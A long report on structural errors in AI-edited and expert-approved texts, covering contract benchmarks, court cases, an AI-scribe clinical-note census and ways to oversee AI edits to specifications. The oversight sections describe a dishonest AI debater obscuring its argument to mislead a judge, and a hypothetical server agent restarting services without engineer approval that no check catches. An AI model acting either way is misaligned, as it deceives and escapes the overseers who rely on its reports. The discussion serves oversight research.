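|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 81% |

Three of the four models flagged contracts without a planted flaw more often than contracts with one. This may be partly because real contracts contain discrepancies of their own, so some of these flags could be correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 92% of the contracts with structural flaws, but it also flagged between 90% and 96% of the contracts with each of the other four kinds of internal contradiction, so the 92% is no evidence that it understood the structure. All four models are well behind current ones.

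Roy Choudhury and colleagues also asked the models to locate and explain the errors. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was one of the four models tested, rated the explanations around 4 out of 5 for clarity but mostly around 2 for completeness. A person who relies on such a review could easily be convinced by a clear explanation and overlook what it leaves out. When the prompt included a worked example, the models missed fewer errors but reported more that weren't there.

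Direct comparison by a model worked much better in Amster and colleagues' test of formal specifications, but none of the errors planted in the test's mathematical statements involved moving a condition. GPT 5.4's judgements of edited documents agreed only weakly with DELEGATE-52's scores.

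## Observed cases in law and clinical records

Disputes about attachment and scope have decided a prison sentence and delayed a £12 million land deal, and one stray word removed a US state's minimum age for marriage. Lawyers or legislators had approved all three texts, and in the first two cases judges disagreed about what the words meant. People wrote these texts, so the cases are evidence about what expert readers miss, whether a person or a machine did the drafting. The best evidence on machine-made documents is a 2026 census of clinical notes that no clinician had yet signed, which found a serious error in about a third of them.

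### A ten-year minimum sentence

In *Lockhart*, a Supreme Court case, a man's minimum prison sentence depended on how much of a list its closing phrase modified. Avondale Lockhart had pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography. The law sets a ten-year minimum for anyone with an earlier state conviction for "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor ...". Lockhart had an earlier conviction for sexually abusing his girlfriend, who was 53, so the minimum applied to him only if "involving a minor or ward" modified the last item alone. The majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, gives his range under the sentencing guidelines as 78 to 97 months. The ten-year minimum was 23 months above the top of that range.

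Six justices applied the phrase to the last item alone. They pointed to a chapter of federal law with the headings "Aggravated sexual abuse", "Sexual abuse" and "Sexual abuse of a minor or ward". The list follows the same order, and only the third heading mentions minors. They also argued that applying the phrase to all three items would make the first two redundant, because any such crime against a minor would already count as abusive sexual conduct involving a minor.

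Kagan (2016), writing for the two dissenters in *Lockhart v. United States*, replied that the chapter has a fourth heading, which the list leaves out. She added that the majority's reading creates just as much redundancy, because a separate item about minors adds nothing if "sexual abuse" already covers victims of any age.

The history of the wording reveals more about review. Congress first used the list in 1996, in a neighbouring provision, and added it to the law on possession in 1998. A 1996 Senate report summarised the state sexual-abuse crimes as those under "any State child abuse law". In 1998, the Justice Department asked Congress for a minimum sentence for people with "a prior conviction for sexual abuse of a minor". Kagan treated both documents as proof that the list covers only crimes against children, while the majority considered them incomplete descriptions.

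Whichever side is right, some experts misjudged the scope of the phrase. If the majority is right, a Senate committee and the Justice Department both described the list as narrower than it is. If Kagan is right, six justices and several appeal courts read it too broadly. Randall and Solan side with Kagan. They note that courts have applied ambiguous modifiers to the nearest item more often than to the whole list, while most people in their reading experiments favored the whole list.

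### "If all of the Conditions have not been discharged"

In 2010 the supermarket chain Asda agreed to acquire a site in Worksop, England, where the developer Dooba would build a superstore. The deal depended on four conditions about planning permission and road works. Either side could cancel "if all of the Conditions have not been discharged" by 23 July 2014. Asda gave notice the next day, and Dooba sued. The outcome depended on whether the clause allowed cancellation if any condition was undischarged, or only if all four were.

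| Conditions met by the deadline | Dooba's reading: cancel if none is met | Asda's reading: cancel unless all are met |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Can't cancel | Can't cancel |
| **One, two or three** | **Can't cancel** | **Can cancel** |
| None | Can cancel | Can cancel |

Four conditions can be met or unmet in 16 combinations, and the two readings disagree in 14 of them.

The first judge, Chief Master Marsh, ruled for Asda in January 2016. He thought "all" could mean "any" in this clause, whose purpose was to give both sides a clear final date. In *Dooba v. McLagan*, Halpern (2016) reversed that decision in November. He considered Dooba's reading the grammatical one, and he noticed that the preceding sub-paragraph begins "If any of the Conditions have not been discharged", so the drafter evidently used "any" when that was the intended meaning.

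The rest of the contract didn't settle the question. Another clause let either side cancel if the planning condition had not been met by the same deadline. Dooba's reading made the disputed clause redundant, because the planning condition is always unmet when no condition has been met, while Asda's made the planning clause redundant, because the disputed clause already covered it. Asda also had no use for the site unless all four conditions were met. Halpern accepted that this would have been a strong argument for Asda's reading if the disputed clause had stood alone, but other clauses already set a separate time limit for each condition. He called the rival arguments "finely balanced".

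Language Log's *Lawyers should learn linguistics, part infinity* criticises Halpern's appeal to "strict Boolean logic". Logic permits either scope, and the English sentence doesn't specify which. The article quotes a US pension regulation that allows a penalty "if all of the information required under this part is not provided" on time. The regulation can hardly mean that a company avoids the penalty by sending a single page.

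The judgment contains two slips of the kind at issue. One paragraph has Dooba arguing that nobody can cancel "unless all of the Conditions have been satisfied", which is the reverse of its case. The sentence needs "unsatisfied" or another "not". A later paragraph discusses the word "all" in sub-paragraph 3.3, which doesn't contain that word. The disputed clause is 2.3. Both slips remained in the approved version, although readers can correct them from the context and neither affected the result.

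One condition was unmet at the deadline, but the parties disagreed about the other three. According to Falcon Chambers' *Dooba Developments Ltd v McLagan Investments Ltd*, a summary from the chambers of the barristers who won the appeal, those three had to go to trial after the ruling. If Dooba had met even one of them in time, Asda had no right to cancel. On the first judge's reading, no trial would have been needed.

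### A marriage law with an extra "not"

In 2007 the Arkansas legislature passed an act to "Reconcile Inconsistencies Regarding the Minimum Age to Marry", as Lowering the Bar's *Ruling on Typo Means It’s Still Okay for Young’uns to Marry* quotes its title. Lawmakers meant to set the age at 18 but let pregnant minors marry with their parents' consent. The act instead gave that option to anyone "younger than eighteen (18) years of age and who is not pregnant". This let boys and non-pregnant girls of any age marry with parental consent. The same phrase also appears in the act's next paragraph, so reviewers had two chances to notice it.

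The House passed the bill on its first attempt. The Daily Register reported that the Senate rejected it, then approved it five days later. Senator Percy Malone said he had voted for it because it had the "safeguard" of parental consent. The safeguard was in the text, but it applied to the wrong group of minors. A reviewer of the server agent's permissions would make a similar mistake by checking only that an engineer's approval still appears in the list.

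Strictly speaking, this wasn't a structural error, because somebody had added a word. A word-by-word comparison with a correct draft would have exposed it. But it had much the same effect as a misplaced condition, because the sentence read well and covered the wrong cases.

The error was harder to correct than to find. A state commission that fixes typing and technical errors in laws removed the "not", and a group of legislators objected that it had exceeded its powers. One senator told CBS News that the difference between being pregnant and not being pregnant will rarely be a typographical error. In October a judge agreed that the commission had changed the law's meaning, which only lawmakers could do. Fox News' *Attempt to rewrite law allowing toddlers to marry with parental consent fails* reports that the case concerned a 17-year-old girl who had her mother's permission. County officials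 had refused her a marriage licence, although she could have married under both the old law, which let girls marry at 16, and the literal words of the new one. The judge ruled that she should have the licence.

The legislature repealed the law in 2008 and restored the old minimum ages. Under the Arkansas Code section *Marriage of underage parties voidable*, under-age marriages made between 30 July 2007 and 2 April 2008 remain valid unless a court annuls them.

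### How the legal problems came to light

In *Lockhart* and the Asda case, the wording mattered only once a situation arose in which the two readings gave different results. A repeat offender whose earlier victim was a child gets the ten-year minimum on either reading, so the question arises only for someone like Lockhart, whose earlier victim was an adult. Asda and Dooba had no reason to argue about "all … not" until the deadline passed, four years after they signed. In Arkansas, lawmakers realised what they had passed only after their session had ended, according to Fox News' *Arkansas fixes law that allowed anyone — newborns included — to marry*.

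Cases like these show that such problems can get past expert readers, but not how often. Law reports contain only disputes that somebody had enough at stake to take to court, so they leave out closing modifiers that every reader understood correctly and those that everyone misread without noticing. *Lockhart* and the Asda case also lack an agreed source that would show which reading was intended. They show that experts approved text with an uncertain structure, which is weaker evidence than a case in which a condition is known to have moved.

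A court case might not reveal that an AI model had moved a condition while redrafting a contract. Tracing the error would require the earlier draft, the new version and a record of which changes the model made. Halpern followed an approach that disregards evidence of what either party privately intended, so a judge applying it could settle the meaning of the final wording without learning that it differed from what the parties had meant to sign.

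### Notes by AI scribes

Clinical notes are easier to check, because a transcript of the consultation can serve as the source. Fox, Markham and colleagues, who tested LLM judges on such notes, also counted the errors in notes from commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations for clinicians to sign. In *One note in three* (2026), they put 142 consultations through three of these products and collected 565 notes. The consultations were 57 recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 American encounters and 40 scripts that the researchers wrote.

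They looked for errors in three stages:

1. Claude Opus 5 made twelve passes over each note. Eleven looked for one known kind of error each, and the last looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each proposed error, and the researchers kept the 5,898 that it rated medium or high.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately compared each remaining error with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model decided when they disagreed.

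This left 618 findings, which represent roughly 265 distinct errors because several passes could report the same error. At least one finding remained in 177 of the notes (31.3%).

Two clinicians then checked samples without knowing what the models had decided. One, a study author, agreed with 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But their samples also included 13 suspected errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of them genuine. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to accept whatever they are asked to check. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

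The census has other limits. The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a real clinic might have supplied the names and dates they invented. Without invented names and dates, the share of notes with a finding falls to 24.8%. The share also varied from 43.4% for the British recordings to 13.5% for one set of scripts, so the overall figure depends on the mix of consultations. No clinician reviewed the notes for signature, so the census can't show how many errors would have reached a patient's record.

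### Right words in the wrong relation

Many of the findings were wrong numbers, omissions or inventions. Others kept what someone had said but changed how it related to the rest of the consultation. The researchers sorted most of the findings into 17 groups, and six of these contain clear examples of this second kind of error. Each count covers a whole group, so it may include other kinds of error too.

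| What happened in the consultation | What the note recorded | Findings in the group | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient described symptoms by telephone | The clinician observed them in an examination | 42 | 10 |
| A heart tracing still had to be arranged | The clinic had done it that day | 32 | 11 |
| The patient's maternal grandmother had had cancer | The patient's mother had had it | 18 | 1 |
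| The clinician offered a choice of two antibiotics | The clinician had prescribed both | 14 | 4 |
| The clinician suggested a thumb splint, then withdrew it | The splint was on | 11 | 1 |
| Sudden weight gain was a reason to get in touch urgently | It was part of the instructions for a routine booking | 10 | 4 |

The last row is a plain attachment error, in which a warning sign moved from one instruction to another. In the antibiotics example, "or" became "and", which changed the grouping.

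In the telephone cases, accurate information appeared under the wrong heading. A patient's description of a rash, for example, reads as the clinician's own observation when it is placed under "examination" instead of "history". During one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note had a physical-examination section that described the rash. Two of the three products made this kind of error. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of the other consultations took place remotely, so nobody can calculate a rate from the count of ten consultations.

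In one conversation, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately corrected this by saying, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One product's note reads "Thumb spica applied", which repeats the clinician's words but reverses the decision. Searching the transcript for "thumb spica" would not reveal the error, because the clinician did say those words before withdrawing the proposal. Some of the notes also contradicted their own treatment plan. All 11 findings came from this one conversation and amount to about two distinct errors, one from each of two products. They show that the mistake happens but provide almost no evidence of how often.

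### How the count depends on the reviewer

To measure how much their method affected the result, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 proposed errors, under a more lenient instruction. This time the model was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor. They compared the results with the original verdicts on the same notes.

| Reviewer | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
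|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to break ties | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction made far more difference than adding reviewers. The notes were the same throughout, so the figure of "one note in three" depends on the strict standard as much as on the scribes. Fox and colleagues don't regard either standard as the correct one.

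The review standard matters most for errors that resemble structural ones. In this sample, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of the proposed errors in which text appeared under the wrong heading, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%. A strict reviewer can check a dose by comparing two numbers, but can nearly always defend a misplaced sentence because the information is somewhere in the note. Across the whole census, the panel upheld 32.2% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements, 5.2% of those involving the wrong heading, and 4.5% of those in which a plan or possibility was changed to a completed action. The 618 findings therefore probably under-represent structural errors relative to wrong numbers.

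## Overseeing AI edits to specifications

A specification is harder to review than most documents because people use it as the standard for judging other things. If an AI edit moves a condition and a reviewer approves it, the tests and training data later derived from the text will contain the same mistake. Reviewers often find more errors with AI help, but they seldom look far beyond what the AI points out, and the experiments with people have not tested structural errors. The most promising safeguard is a set of test cases that people agree on before the edit, though the direct evidence for it comes from three very small experiments.

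### When the standard itself is wrong

Suppose the company with the server agent approves the faulty list, which lets the agent restart a service without an engineer's approval. The company then asks a model to write tests from the list. In one test, a service stalls when no engineer is available, and the correct response is to restart it. The agent does so and passes. Training on examples based on the list teaches the agent that it needn't ask, and an auditor who compares the agent's conduct with the list finds no breach. The tests, training and audit all miss the error because they rely on the same faulty list. A reviewer can find it only by consulting the old version or someone who remembers what the rule was for.

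Zietsman (2026) makes a similar argument about code in *The Specification as Quality Gate*. If one model writes a program and another reviews it with no other information, the reviewer can only check the program against itself. Zietsman proposes writing the specification as tests that a computer can run. This works for code, but somebody still has to check the specification.

One of Zietsman's experiments accidentally showed how much a reviewer depends on having the correct rule to check against. Claude reviewed five short functions, each with one planted bug. In the first version, comments in the code stated the correct rule, so Claude only had to notice that the code didn't match. After Zietsman replaced those comments with neutral ones, Claude missed one bug in all five attempts and another in one of the five.

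### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, including which instructions take priority when a user and a developer disagree. Anthropic's constitution has a similar role for its Claude models. Both companies use models to turn these documents into tests or training data, but neither describes a model rewriting the document itself in its account of the drafting.

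According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from many departments approve the final version. The account doesn't mention drafting by models, but it describes much of the writing as "really translation", in which staff simplify and reorganise existing work and try to keep its intent. This carries the same risks as any other transformation, whoever does it. OpenAI also acknowledges that nobody can keep all the behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head. Anthropic's announcement of its January 2026 constitution says that the company asked earlier Claude models and outside experts for input, but doesn't specify whether any of the wording came from Claude.

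Once the constitution is written, Claude uses it to generate example conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on both. A misplaced exception in it could therefore affect many training examples before anyone noticed.

OpenAI's tests have more human checks. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts covering 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts and a short marking guide for each. At least one researcher reviewed every prompt. People labelled sample responses as compliant or not, and the researchers checked that the marking guides led to the same verdicts. An automated grader then receives the Model Spec, the conversation and the marking guide.

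If an edit changed a clause by mistake, a marking guide written from the new clause would repeat the mistake. An older guide would contradict the new clause, and the grader would have to choose between them. Human labels from before the edit are probably the most useful protection, because they record what people meant without relying on the new text.

OpenAI also publishes the source text of the Model Spec in a public repository and plans to add new versions there, so outsiders can run a diff on each update.

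### People reviewing with AI help

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people supervise AI work too large or too difficult for them to check unaided. In one early method, a model writes critiques for a human reviewer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in short summaries. With a model's critiques, reviewers found about 50% more flaws. They also found 50% more of the intended flaws in summaries that people had written to be misleading. Most of the flaws that the assisted reviewers reported came directly from the model.

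McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested experienced programmers on code containing subtle bugs that other programmers had inserted. The reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece, but CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise code, caught substantially more of the bugs. Reviewers who started from its comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms.

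AI comments can also narrow a reviewer's attention. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports that in an experiment, 29 professional developers kept 89% of the problems an AI review had identified. They concentrated on the places the review mentioned, and they saved no time because they had to verify its comments. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) warns of the same effect on people who supervise reviews of research papers. In the server agent's list, a comment about the approval phrase in the second item could draw attention away from the first item, where the permission has changed.

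More recent evidence from legal work is encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) had 66 law students review real debt-collection files averaging about 55 pages, with ten minutes per case to decide whether it met seven legal requirements. For half of the reviews, an AI assistant recommended a verdict on each requirement and quoted the relevant passages. With the assistant, students were 26% faster and their average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points.

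The published figures also allow a calculation of detection and false alarms for the five requirements that some cases failed.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 67 of 89 (75%) | 75 of 89 (84%) |
| Sound requirements wrongly rejected | About 128 of 931 (14%) | About 70 of 931 (8%) |

Most of the extra detections came from one requirement, that the final request for money must not exceed the original claim. Students found 11 of 18 such defects without the assistant and 17 with it. Checking this requirement involves comparing two documents, as reviewing an edit does, but the students were comparing amounts and types of cost, not the scope of conditions. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students avoided.

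AI help doesn't always improve results. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) found that programmers without AI solved more debugging tasks correctly, and fewer incorrectly, than programmers with it. The experiment tested repairing errors, which requires more than spotting them.

None of these experiments was designed to test structural errors. Some of the bugs inserted into code may have been structural, but McAleese and colleagues don't count them separately.

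### Evidence without a verdict

The kind of help people get from an AI affects how carefully they check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The study focused on the 280 sentences about which its AI fact-checker was least confident. Different groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's work.

Search results and quotations helped most. When the AI's own verdict was right, people who saw only this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong.

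After the pool of reviewers had gained practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the full display with a verdict and a confidence score reduced it. An organisation that tests an AI aid on new reviewers may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

Reviewers of an edited specification might get evidence without a verdict by seeing the old and new passages side by side, along with every other passage that refers to them. They would then decide what each version permits before seeing the AI's opinion. Nobody has tested this on structural errors.

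People may also check less because they expect fewer errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long a reviewer should search when errors become steadily harder to find. The best checking time is

V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R).

Here q is the share of drafts with an error, and κ is the average time to find an existing error. An error wastes c minutes if the reviewer misses it and takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it. When q is below the threshold q†, checking takes more time than it saves.

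Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which gives a threshold of about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, a reviewer who knows this should spend about 12 minutes on each draft and will let through errors in 0.85% of them. A reviewer who believes the rate is 1% will spend less than a minute on each and let through errors in 8.5%, but will look much more productive until someone discovers the errors.

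Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures each. When given an error rate for the drafter that was a tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment tested only one model, so it only suggests how people might behave.

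### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI reviewer misses 40% of errors and a person misses 70%. An error escapes if both miss it:

share that escapes = share the AI misses × share of those that the person also misses.

If the person's and the AI's misses are independent, the person misses 70% of the errors that the AI misses, so 28% of all errors escape (0.4 × 0.7). If the person misses every error that the AI misses, 40% escape, the same as with the AI alone. Both figures assume that the person accepts every correct flag. If the person dismisses a tenth of the AI's correct flags, another 6% of errors escape, which brings the worst case to 46%.

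The two miss rates are realistic for some kinds of review. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of reviews of research papers, the most thorough AI reviewer found 64% of a pool of critical flaws and human reviews found 31%. It is harder to tell how often AI and human reviewers miss the same flaws. McAleese and colleagues found that adding a person didn't noticeably raise the number of bugs caught, which is close to the worst case. Jain and colleagues found more independence. Where their AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, but the majority verdict of unaided people was still right 71.3% of the time. Planted omissions might also reveal a difference between AI and human reviewers, because Fox and colleagues found that AI judges miss omissions much more often than other errors, while physicians in an earlier study didn't.

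Several AI reviewers can also miss the same errors. The eleven systems that Litvak ranked all missed the same seven of 100 planted errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing any particular error would have been about 0.015%, and there would probably have been no error that all of them missed.

False alarms create a separate problem because most edits are sound. Suppose 2% of edits contain an error, and the AI detects 60% of the errors but also flags 5% of the sound edits. Out of 1,000 edits, it flags 12 of the 20 with errors and 49 of the 980 without, so only about one flag in five marks a real error. The other eight errors are among the 939 edits it doesn't flag, so a person who reads only flagged edits will miss them.

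Adding a second AI reviewer with the same rates forces a choice. The table assumes that the two make mistakes independently.

| Rule for flagging an edit | Errors flagged, out of 20 | Sound edits flagged, out of 980 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI reviewer flags it | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| Either of two flags it | 17 | 96 | 15% |
| Both of two flag it | 7 | 2 | 75% |

Requiring reviewers to agree makes their flags much more credible but misses nearly two-thirds of the errors. It also works only if the reviewers don't raise the same false alarms. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some told to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a report of a security flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

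The same work reports that a flood of false alarms led the software project curl to stop offering rewards for reports of security flaws, after AI-generated reports drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests AI reviewers of hardware designs, found that they rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. Asking the AI reviewers for their reasoning before their verdict improved their reviews most. The study also recommends combining different models instead of running the same one repeatedly.

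### Debate over an edit

In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model judges. For an edited specification, one model could argue that the edit preserves the meaning while the other looks for a case that the two versions treat differently. This could help because checking an error is often easier than finding it. A reviewer might overlook the change to the server agent's permissions but immediately understand the objection "the new version allows a restart at night without anyone's approval".

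Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people choose between two statements on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics before and after reading a debate. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single AI adviser made no significant difference. Guessing would be right half the time, so debate corrected some false beliefs but still left many participants wrong. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain that fall.

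The main objection is that a judge may be unable to follow a dispute over a long document. Carro and colleagues gave each debater only three turns and limited each turn to 100 words to keep people's attention. Suppose two models disagree about whether an exception in part 9 overrides a rule in part 2. The answer may depend on a definition, a cross-reference and a clause about which part takes priority. Both models can quote the document accurately, so a judge who verifies only the quotations has not checked how these provisions fit together.

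A dishonest debater could also make the argument so complicated that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't locate the faulty step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument and have proposed debate rules to limit it, but that work is mostly theoretical.

Earlier experiments with debate had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently improve on letting the judges answer directly. The reviewer of a long specification falls between these two cases, since they can read the whole text but have too little time to study it. Jain and colleagues' one-round version of debate neither helped nor harmed people checking facts.

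Debate over edits would probably work best if the challenger had to name one concrete case and the passages that decide it. The judge could then settle a narrow question without following every argument. But debate would not expose a moved condition that both models miss.

### What the finished text can't reveal

Court rules on AI often rely on careful human review. In *From Process to Evidence*, a July 2026 paper on reliance on legal AI, Williams argues that such review can't do everything those rules expect. Williams examined the New York court system's rules and guidance, under which lawyers must understand their AI tools and carefully review the results. A lawyer can look up an invented citation because it appears in the draft, but nothing in the draft points to a controlling precedent that was left out. Williams argues that the only way to find the missing precedent is to redo the research.

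The argument is strongest for documents that a model writes from scratch. A transformed document has a source, so a reviewer can find a missing exception by comparing the two versions. But someone who reads only the new version is in the position Williams describes, and cannot tell that a condition has moved or is missing. Even with the source, a reviewer has to work out what each condition governs, which means redoing part of the model's work.

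Williams also criticises institutions for prescribing training, checklists and approval steps without knowing how often the tools fail or how often reviewers notice. A rule that a person must approve every AI edit has the same weakness unless somebody measures what that person catches.

### Comparing working arrangements

An organisation can change how it makes edits as well as how it reviews them. The arrangements below address different weaknesses, and no study has compared them on the same specification.

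#### Small edits instead of full rewrites

The simplest arrangement is to ask for one change at a time and have a program reject changes outside the chosen passage. This gives the reviewer less to compare and prevents unrequested rewriting, which models often do in code. The evidence is indirect. Models damaged long documents more than short ones in DELEGATE-52, and developers preferred to review smaller repairs.

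Restricting where the model may write increases the number of approvals needed. The main objection is that a small edit can make a distant passage wrong, and the restriction also prevents the model from updating that passage. Small risks also accumulate. If 2% of edits contain an error and 28% of errors go undetected, the chance of missing at least one error in a hundred edits is about 43%. If 40% go undetected, the chance is about 55%.

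#### A structured master text

People could edit a record with separate fields for each rule's action, conditions and exceptions, and generate the prose from it. The approval requirement would then be a field under "restart a service", so an edit that removed it would show up as a change to that rule. A fixed template is safer than a language model for generating the prose, because a model could move the condition again.

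Building the record takes a lot of work. Datla and colleagues had models extract this kind of record from policy documents and scored the results against human work on a scale from 0 to 1. Their better model scored 0.44 for conditions. When another model judged and repaired the rules, the average score for all fields rose slightly, from 0.36 to 0.39, but the score for conditions fell to 0.43. People would have to check the links carefully before relying on the record.

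The main objection is that much of a specification may not fit into fields. Datla and colleagues' system classed only 59% of its 427 distinct rules as testable, and only a third of the rules from the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's constitution mostly explains reasons and relies on judgement, and OpenAI doesn't expect explicit rules to capture everything important about a model's behaviour. An error in the master record would also spread to every document generated from it.

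#### A list of what governs what

An alternative that takes less work is to keep the prose and maintain the list of relations proposed earlier for AI reviewers, with lines such as "restarting a service requires approval". After each edit, a person or a model would check every line of the list against the new text.

Narrow questions helped AI judges of clinical notes, and Worledge and colleagues offer some evidence that they may help people too. The court had rejected none of 92 sampled cases on the grounds they studied, although six had severe defects. Law students who used an explicit list of requirements and no AI rejected the case in 8 of their 11 reviews of cases with severe defects. The researchers suggest that the list may have helped, but the students also had ten minutes per case, while court staff average about four.

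Somebody has to write the list and update it after every intended change. This work may expose disagreements like those among NormBench's annotators about where exceptions attach, and it is better to settle these before an edit than after. The main objection is that the list protects only the relations on it, and an author who misunderstands the source will record the wrong ones.

#### Test cases agreed before the edit

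A test case describes a situation and the result people want. For example, if a service has stalled and no engineer has approved a restart, the agent must wait. Zietsman compared such cases with AI reviewers in three experiments, each with five planted bugs, and the cases exposed all 15.

One of the bugs was close to an attachment error. Aviation rules require jets to carry a final reserve of 30 minutes' fuel and piston aircraft 45, and the code had swapped the two numbers. Gemini noticed this in all five attempts. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q missed it every time, and Claude confidently defended the swapped values as the official rule. In another experiment, "and" had replaced "or" between two triggers for aircraft maintenance, and Claude found the error in every attempt.

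The test cases got a perfect score, but their author knew where the bugs were, so the experiments show only that the right test case works once somebody has written it. Checking every action against every condition, as described earlier, is a way to write useful cases without knowing which error to expect.

Someone also has to apply a prose specification to each case. A model could read only the new specification, decide the cases, and then compare its answers with the verdicts people gave before the edit. A person would review any disagreement, since the model might have misread a sound edit. The model might also give the sensible answer even when the text is faulty, so agreement wouldn't prove the edit was right.

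People may find specific cases easier to discuss than a long document. When OpenAI sought public views on the Model Spec in 2025, it asked people to review selected prompts and responses instead of the whole text. The exercise collected opinions but didn't measure whether people found errors.

The main burden is writing enough cases, and fewer than three per clause won't cover a rule with several conditions and exceptions. A more serious problem is that intended changes require new verdicts for some cases. If the model that edits the specification also updates the cases, both can contain the same mistake. A person should approve the new verdicts before the model edits the text, and the model should not be able to alter them.

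#### Planted errors to measure reviewers

An organisation can also put known structural errors into some of the edits its reviewers receive. This would measure how often they catch bad edits and accept good ones, which is the evidence Williams finds missing. It would also show whether an AI aid helps reviewers find errors that the AI misses.

A small sample of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. But each planted error takes time to write and review, and somebody has to make sure it never reaches the approved specification.

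The main objection is again that planted errors may not be realistic. *RTLReviewBench* found that artificial bugs hid weaknesses that real bugs revealed. Saving the structural errors that models actually make and planting them in later edits would reduce this problem.

Measuring reviewers doesn't show that an AI editor is safe enough to leave unchecked. In Lijo's example, where a missed error wastes ten hours, showing that would take 352 carefully audited drafts in a row with no errors. If a missed error wasted a hundred hours, it would take nearly 3,600. These figures hold only if future edits resemble the audited ones, which they may not when the model, the specification or the kind of edit changes.
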